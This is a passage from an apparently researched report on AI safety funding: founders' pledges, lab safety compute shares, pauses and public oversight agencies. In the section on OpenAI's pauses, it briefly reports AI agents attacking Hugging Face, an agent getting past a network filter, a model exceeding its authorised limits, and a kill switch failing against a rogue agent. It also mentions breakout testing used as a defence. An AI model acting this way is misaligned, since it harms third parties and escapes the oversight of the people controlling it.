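That is close to a written version of the self-funding claim, but Anthropic hasn't said the money is for AI safety. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the company's announcement mentioned large gifts to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people. The announcement gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that the fund is a company Anthropic wholly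 owns, rather than an independent charity. Anthropic hasn't yet explained who will decide how the fund spends its money.

Under the third promise, Anthropic adds shares of its own when employees give shares to charity. About half of its staff take part, and it had about 5,300 employees at the time of the flotation. These gifts may do more for AI safety than the corporate fund, since many employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, but they can give to other causes instead.

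### When the money can move, and where it might go

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. These restrictions, called a lock-up, stop insiders from flooding the market straight after a flotation. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the main stages in the prospectus:

- On the first trading day, insiders other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares.
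- By early February 2027, the total that they may sell rises to about 1.6 billion.
- Just after the annual results for 2026, up to 1.7 billion more become available.
- By mid-May 2027 at the latest, up to another 3 billion do.

According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many will then have to wait 60 days to sell. An employee who decides after a frightening incident to sell shares and fund safety research could therefore have to wait two months for the cash.

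The share price can also change a lot during such a wait. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), and closed the next day at $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Over those two days, the paper value of the founders' pledge fell from about $150 billion to $119 billion, a loss of about seventeen times what the thirteen funders together expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

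How much safety work this wealth pays for depends on choices its owners haven't made. If the founders gave 2% of their $112 billion to AI safety over twenty years, the field would get $112 million a year, a small addition to what it has now. If they gave 10% over ten years, it would get $1.1 billion a year, more than half the expected total for 2026. If they gave 30% over five years, it would get $6.7 billion a year.

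A wider estimate gives a similar result. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May 2026 that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double the 2026 total. Intended giving may not become grants, and turning grants into useful work is a separate problem.

Most of the causes named so far are outside AI safety. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for new donors. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on jobs. It is also paying for a fellowship, Claude Corps, which gives at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). These may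 all be good uses of money, and the free use of Claude may also win Anthropic some customers, but none of them makes a dangerous AI system easier to control.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also said the foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", but set no deadline. Later funding rounds have changed the size and value of the stake.

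The foundation's plans for its first year of grants were much smaller. In June 2026 it said it intended to invest more than $1 billion over the following year across several programmes. It was also finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, about 0.1% of what its stake was worth in 2025.

Nobody outside the foundation can tell how much of this is AI safety work. AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. According to Manifund, the foundation hadn't published a list of these grants by November 1, so Manifund's $250 million forecast for 2026 is mostly guesswork.

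According to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes and approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation could meet it before grantees receive all the money.

The foundation's AI resilience team had only three publicly named members by November, which may explain part of the delay. This money is more secure than the Anthropic founders' pledges in one respect, because the foundation already owns the shares and no founder has to decide to give them up. But OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing, so the foundation can't sell shares on an exchange to fund grants.

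### The last time a new fortune arrived

One boom in donations to AI safety has already ended badly. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, named after his exchange. They hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year on protecting humanity's long-term future, with AI safety as one of the fund's main causes. By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

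In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw their deposits, but the exchange didn't have the money and went bankrupt within days. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had left jobs or hired people because of those promises had to look for other money at the same time as many others in their field.

Charities could also lose money they had already received, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover its gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, later agreed to pay FTX's estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

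FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. The administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. AI growth had made FTX's shares much more valuable, but by then none of the gain could go to safety research.

Unlike FTX's wealth, Anthropic's doesn't depend on stolen deposits, and its donors can sell shares on a public market once the lock-up ends. But grantees might come to rely on it in a similar way. A charity that hires people for five years because it expects donations from unsold shares has fixed costs and an income that can halve. If a serious AI accident led investors to sell AI shares, safety budgets would shrink just as the need for them became obvious.

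Effective altruists still depend too heavily on one funder in AI safety, although Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that they have learned not to. Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table and would supply 54% in 2026. A few thousand Anthropic employees would make the donor list much longer, but most of their wealth would depend on Anthropic's share price.

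Future grants from some older charitable money may also come to depend partly on AI. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and an Anthropic director, set up a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor recommends a grant. The fund expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares in the flotation.

### Donors who would lose money if AI slowed down

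Suppose an Anthropic employee owns shares worth $10 million and has promised half of them to AI safety charities. Congress then considers a law that would make AI safer but cut Anthropic's share price by 40%. The law would cost the employee $2 million and the charities another $2 million. An employee who had promised all the shares would lose nothing personally, but would still have an unselfish reason to hope the law failed, because the charities would lose $4 million.

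Selling the shares early would remove the conflict, but the lock-up prevents most employees from doing so. For at least the next few months, many potential large donors to AI safety will hold most of their wealth in a company that a slowdown would hurt.

Coefficient has tried to remove this conflict from its own work because it wants its AI policy grants to be independent of any stake in companies the policy would affect. It sometimes invests in companies working on AI or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it said that by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, according to an account from the malaria charity that Manifund cites.

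This independence means that if one of the companies does very well, the profit goes to mosquito nets and none of it returns to AI safety. Coefficient has deliberately removed the link between AI profits and safety funding that the self-funding claim depends on. The separation isn't perfect, since Coefficient still wants malaria charities to have more money, but it no longer has to choose between a good policy and its own investments.

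The Astralis Foundation instead screens its donors, taking no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors in several countries, and none of them dominates. It expected to give about $100 million in 2026, around 5% of the thirteen funders' total, so a funder can refuse AI money and still be fairly large. Refusing it would be harder for the whole field if AI fortunes came to supply most of the field's budget.

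A donor can own AI shares and still want to fund restrictions on AI. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and the causes he wants to support include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. But he was already rich when he invested, and an employee whose wealth is all in Anthropic shares has more to lose.

Money from older fortunes also comes with conditions, though they don't come from a wish to protect AI profits. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, because its funders objected to the recipient's public statements. The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds says it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

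Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This keeps the company from using a charitable fund to buy influence over its own regulation. It also prevents the fund from paying for campaigns to pass safety laws, even if that would be the best use of its money. Anthropic has separately donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy, but in that case the company chooses which campaign to support.

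The founders have the largest conflict of interest. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus shows less commitment and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

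If a slowdown halved the share price, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion less, a loss about thirty times what the thirteen funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Amodei might well accept that loss if he thought the danger was serious enough. But charities counting on the pledge would also lose money, which could make them less willing to ask Anthropic to slow down.

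## What AI companies spend on safety when rivals press them

Most of the money and the most capable models stay inside the frontier labs, whatever donors decide. Whether rapid AI progress funds its own safety work therefore depends heavily on how the labs spend their own budgets, and they publish very little about that.

### The few figures that exist

The best public figure comes from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the company calls the estimate conservative. Some work, such as RLHF, could therefore fall outside the 6%.

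The 6% figure is reasonably clear, but news reports disagree about what Anthropic's other published figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the research that AI carried out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing that AI-driven research used, which would not measure safety work at all. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg) gives a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research.

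Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. If the sample week was typical, 6% of the half-year bill would be about $540 million. This is a rough ceiling on spending for safety computing as Anthropic defines it, because the 6% applies only to research and part of the bill paid for serving customers. If serving customers used a quarter of the computing, the figure would be about $400 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

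These figures leave out salaries, and Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. A week is also a short sample, because a lab's safety share might be low while it trains a big model and high while it tests the finished one.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its numbers would shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. This suggests that competition affects how the company uses its computers. But the remark covers several measurements, including how much research AI does, so Anthropic isn't admitting that rivals hold down its safety share.

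OpenAI's nearest equivalent is hard to compare. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such an overhead usually applies to the monitored work, which may be only part of the total. For example, if 100 units of work need 20 units of monitoring, and the company uses another 200 units for unmonitored work, monitoring takes about 6% of all its computing.

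Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable figures. Without them, nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low for a frontier lab, and one week of data isn't enough to tell whether the share is rising.

### Promises that changed

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. The pledge runs until July 2027, but OpenAI isn't known to have published any accounts showing whether it is keeping the pledge.

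Safety research could also go short of money because a chief executive has little interest in it, even without competition. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

The evidence of competitive pressure on testing is more direct. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, while some had less than a week for o3, a much more capable model. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is probably part of the explanation. But one GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

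In the same month, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

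A sensible argument for the clause is that strict limits on one model protect fewer people if anyone can already use another company's model to plan a biological attack. But the clause also lets the least careful company influence the standards of a more careful one. OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause.

Anthropic's change went further. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it removed that commitment and promised to publish safety goals and grade itself against them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would be no safer if one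 company paused while the others kept moving quickly.

Kaplan's explanation is the clearest support from inside a lab for the erosion claim. He had an interest in blaming rivals, since competition sounds like a better reason for a change of mind than the money a pause would cost. But his argument also matches what the race models predict for a lab that expects its rivals to go fast.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it. If wealth alone made a lab more cautious, Anthropic should have found the pledge easier to keep. Tech Trenches, a blog, doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change. A simpler explanation is that the pledge didn't constrain Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from any level of danger that would have triggered a pause. By the time Anthropic dropped it in 2026, the models were more dangerous, so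 the pledge was starting to matter, and a pause would have cost the company much more money.

Anthropic had made a smaller retreat earlier. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, including the warning signs it would test for, before it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had defined broad thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

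Published analysis is a weaker safeguard than a promise to stop, and it is useful only if it is good. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

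### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence against the erosion claim comes from the second half of 2026, when both leading labs held back work that their rivals could have used to overtake them.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release on August 18, about a month after it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The company said it wanted to take the time needed to meet its standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meanwhile, Meta was speeding up. Anthropic at first saw no need to pause, but by the end of August it had suspended some of its riskier training.

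OpenAI stopped more training in September, after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Then it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

By November OpenAI had changed its routine as well as its schedule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of research or release. Frontier models no longer have live internet access during training, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

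Incidents explain these decisions better than revenue does. OpenAI disbanded safety teams and shortened its tests during years of revenue growth, whereas the pause came within weeks of the attack's discovery. Revenue probably made the pauses easier to afford, but nothing suggests that it prompted them.

The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the company was fixing a dangerous fault while reporters and politicians were asking about it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of internal caution, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the model reached the public. But those tests took place after the scandal, and the same result might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

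David Robinson, who left his job as OpenAI's safety transparency lead in 2026, criticized the company in The Atlantic for fixing things only after they go wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Robinson is a critic who resigned, but the order of events supports him. His complaint is also a serious problem for the claim that AI progress pays for its own safety work, because a lab that pays for safety after each accident depends on the accidents being small enough to survive.

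The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and OpenAI was automating its research at the same time. On September 6, its chief scientist said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

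Anthropic gave a different reason for slowing down. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the paragraph quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

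Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay looks smaller compared with the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working twice as fast could stop completely for six weeks of a 26-week period and still achieve about 50% more than in the same period the year before. Anthropic delayed only one part of its work, so the real loss should be less.

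Outsiders can't check how much the delay changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough to start. The prospectus offers some reassurance, since it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, and a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. The disclosure also means that Anthropic made the decision before its flotation, when it hadn't yet received the money from the sale.

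Anthropic had plenty of money before then, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz. This supports the self-funding claim, because a lab with a month's cash left would have found it very hard to delay its next product. But Anthropic was already rich in February, when it gave up its pledge to pause, so wealth may have allowed the delay but can't fully explain it.

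Self-interest may have helped too. A rival or a foreign government that stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic would lose control of its most valuable property. Growth gives a lab more to protect, as in the two-lab game, but this motive doesn't lead it to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people.

Growth can also make a delay more expensive. Anthropic's contracts for computing from SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate comes to roughly $4.3 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many such costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use, so slow growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's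 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A lab that slows its capability research can use the freed chips to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a lab's computing to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from about 20% to 51%. If there are enough customers, the lab could earn more this year than it would have by racing, but it risks having a worse model than its rivals next year.

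Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some funds had to buy the shares because the company was joining widely used indexes at the end of that day, so the rise doesn't mean investors liked the delay. But such a large rise would have been surprising if they had expected a six-week delay to do serious damage.

Anthropic has also accepted delays. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, so the rule's effect depends on how Anthropic distinguishes safety work from capability work.

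Anthropic has also reportedly moved about 150 engineers, nearly 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy work, though customers also pay for reliability and privacy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with making substantial sacrifices at times and finds its conduct deeply disappointing at others. That seems fair, and such a mixed record makes it hard to predict what Anthropic would do if a delay might mean losing the lead for good.

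### What customers pay for

Faults are expensive for a lab with big business customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Two business customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue, or about $3.3 billion of its $16.3 billion in first-half revenue, so a complaint from even one of them could alarm the company.

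These customers also care about how capable the model is, perhaps more. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He thinks it lost ground to OpenAI and others because users disliked several of its models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the first month of that quarter, and some customers may have left OpenAI over it. But on his account, Anthropic's more cautious reputation didn't attract enough customers to make up for its weaker products, though one quarter is weak evidence.

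Customers' demands sometimes make safety work harder. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, meaning the lab doesn't keep their conversations. The logging system that Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies would store no transcripts of this work for anyone to examine later. A bank has good reasons to want this privacy, but it makes misuse of the model harder to discover afterwards.

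The public is more worried about AI than customers' behaviour suggests. In a survey by Anthropic, 44% of Americans picked putting safety ahead of growth as one of the best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, and 47% picked making companies legally liable for harm. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who answer this way may still use whichever chatbot writes the best emails, because switching wouldn't make the industry any safer. They are likely to have more influence by voting than by changing their subscription.

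### Asking rivals to slow down too

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that slowing down alone is difficult because safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve itself. But new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

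The prospectus also describes a reason for Anthropic to care about its rivals' safety. A serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The same fear led American nuclear utilities to pay for shared inspections, but unlike AI companies, they had little to gain from getting ahead of one another.

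Amodei proposed in September that the labs slow down together. Apart from the Hugging Face attack, his main reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which was speeding up progress. He wanted the labs to cooperate voluntarily under a legal waiver until the government regulated the pace, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Without a waiver, competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may break competition law.

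Amodei's case is strong evidence about the pressure on labs, because he ran one with more than enough money to slow down and still wanted other labs to slow down with it. His call for a slowdown was also convenient for Anthropic, which was having a bad quarter and stood to gain if its rivals eased off. But ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considers clearly the best model available, so a wish to catch up doesn't explain why Amodei was still asking for a slowdown in November.

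Amodei's rivals agreed more about the danger than about how to address it. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted them to rely on independent evaluators. Huang, whose company sells most AI chips, later called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", but also said that labs should shut down if their experiments had become unsafe.

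Others thought Amodei was asking for far too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, a six-week delay is far too short, however much of their budgets the labs spend on safety during it.

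### How to tell erosion from growth

Safety work at the leading labs almost certainly increased in 2026, which is compatible with both claims. Measuring the safety share in the same way for several years, along with the testing time for each release, would help to show whether growth or competition has the larger effect. In an invented example, a lab reports these figures:

| | First year | Third year |
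|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 100 | 400 |
| Safety computing | 6 | 20 |
| Safety share of research computing | 6% | 5% |
| Weeks of testing per release | 12 | 6 |

This lab could truthfully announce that it had more than tripled its safety computing, even though safety's share of its total computing has fallen and its testers have half as long to find problems in models that are probably more dangerous. The self-funding claim would look much better if the share had risen to 10% and the testing time had stayed at 12 weeks.

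Even a steady share of computing for safety research might not be enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling the computing with the same labour makes progress about 37% faster. If safety research responds in the same way, a constant share speeds up safety and capability equally. In 2023 Altman wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. In this model, that requires either a rising share of computing for safety or safety researchers who get more out of the same computing.

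Safety shares are also comparable only if they are measured against the same total. In Dean and Larsen's example of a typical lab, research with little benefit to capabilities uses 4% of all computing, which is about 6% of research computing. Adding the systems that watch for misuse by customers brings safety to 8% of all computing. A lab that switched from the first measure to the third could double its reported safety share without running any more experiments.

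Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log all its computing and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The breakdown would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab says don't improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, add that doubtful cases should count as capability work, much as such cases did in Anthropic's 6% figure.

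This system would be better at detecting a broken promise to slow down than at detecting a small change in safety spending. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is larger than the 4% in their example, so a lab could report an adequate safety share while doing almost no safety research.

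Testing time is easier to count, but a shorter test isn't always worse. A lab with good automated tests might learn more in two weeks than it once did in ten. It would need to publish what the testers tried, what they found and how long they had. It should also report when a test led it to delay or cancel a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A falling share still wouldn't prove that competition was responsible, because a lab might have run out of useful experiments or lost interest in safety. A better test would compare releases that come soon after a rival's launch with those that don't. If labs usually test a model for ten weeks, but for only six when a rival has just released a better one, competition is the most likely reason. Each lab has only a few major releases a year, so the comparison would need several years of records from all of them. Anthropic says it will publish its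 new measurements regularly, but so far it has reported a safety share for only one week.

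## Public oversight of AI and who pays for it

The labs themselves report what share of their resources goes to safety and how long they test their models. In principle, a government agency could check those figures and test new models itself. Britain and the United States each announced an agency for testing AI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Taxpayers fund both agencies, and neither can force a lab to cooperate.

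### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release and researches ways to make them safer. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. Two years later the government gave it another £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That money came from a £2 billion AI plan, which Highways Magazine says covers the four financial years from 2026-27. If the institute spends the £240 million evenly, it will have £60 million a year, so its budget has roughly levelled off while the industry has been growing very fast.

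The next increase came in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but gave no time period. Spread over the same four years, the money would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year.

The technology industry had asked for more money for the institute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry's trade association, techUK, lists it among the requests that the government granted. In the 1920s, American aviation companies likewise wanted federal safety rules and left taxpayers to pay for them.

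OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to a different British project, a new biosecurity laboratory. They will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government puts in £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, because an AI company with spare chips can run its models cheaply. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so it won't oversee the companies that supply it.

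### America's centre

The American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the sources still call it CAISI.

CAISI received $10 million in each financial year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in CAISI's yearly allocation about every three hours.

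Several people have proposed giving it more:

| CAISI's yearly budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Provided by Congress for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with half of a two-year federal technology loan | $15 million |
| In a bill before the House of Representatives | $20 million |
| Requested by the White House for 2027 | $28 million |
| What the bill's sponsor thinks it needs | About $100 million |

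*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from CAISI's parent agency, includes the White House request and puts CAISI's 2026 budget slightly higher, at $11 million. The request would cut the parent agency's laboratory funding by 14%, so the government seems to be giving AI testing priority over other work.

When a House committee considered the bill in June, its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason: House rules capped the bill at $20 million.

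Even if the bill passes, Congress has to approve the money in a separate vote, and it may approve less than the bill allows, as it did with oil spill research. The 2027 fiscal year began in October, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) was still a draft on November 12.

Most of the frontier labs are in the United States, but Britain's institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its US counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer. This suggests that a larger AI industry does not necessarily lead a country to spend more on oversight.

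### Whether the agencies can act on what they find

CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, in Transformer's view, but no one is required to follow their advice. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, but its tests apparently had little influence on the decision, which came instead from a dispute among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

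The White House has also weakened CAISI's independence. In April it removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A bigger budget wouldn't fix any of this. The House bill might help a little, because it would write CAISI's role into law and make the centre harder to sideline.

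Britain's institute also belongs to a government department and has no power to stop a release. But its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published vulnerabilities it found in their models. The same reports list none found by CAISI. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much AI safety research, so the newsletter isn't a neutral judge of how much oversight there should be, but these comparisons are easy to check.

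The institute depends on the labs being willing to show it their models early, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even though they provide none of its core budget.

### A shared fund for alignment research

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and donors to fund research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund has more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the charity Schmidt Sciences, according to Manifund. The project doesn't list how much each gave, but OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was contributing $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

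OpenAI said its money would not affect how the project selects grants. This matters because a funder can mislead people just by choosing which questions get studied, as the tobacco companies did. In a pooled fund run by a public body, OpenAI can't choose which questions its share funds, and a researcher whose results embarrass OpenAI doesn't have to ask OpenAI for the next grant.

A company can still decline to contribute again. The £27 million is also less than half of the institute's annual spending, and voluntary gifts don't rise automatically as the industry grows.

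### Europe's fines and the missing levy

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which planned in 2024 to give it about 140 staff. The EU began enforcing its AI Act in August 2026, and the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the fixed fines on American mines, the 3% limit rises with a company's revenue. At Anthropic's first-half revenue rate, it would be almost $1 billion.

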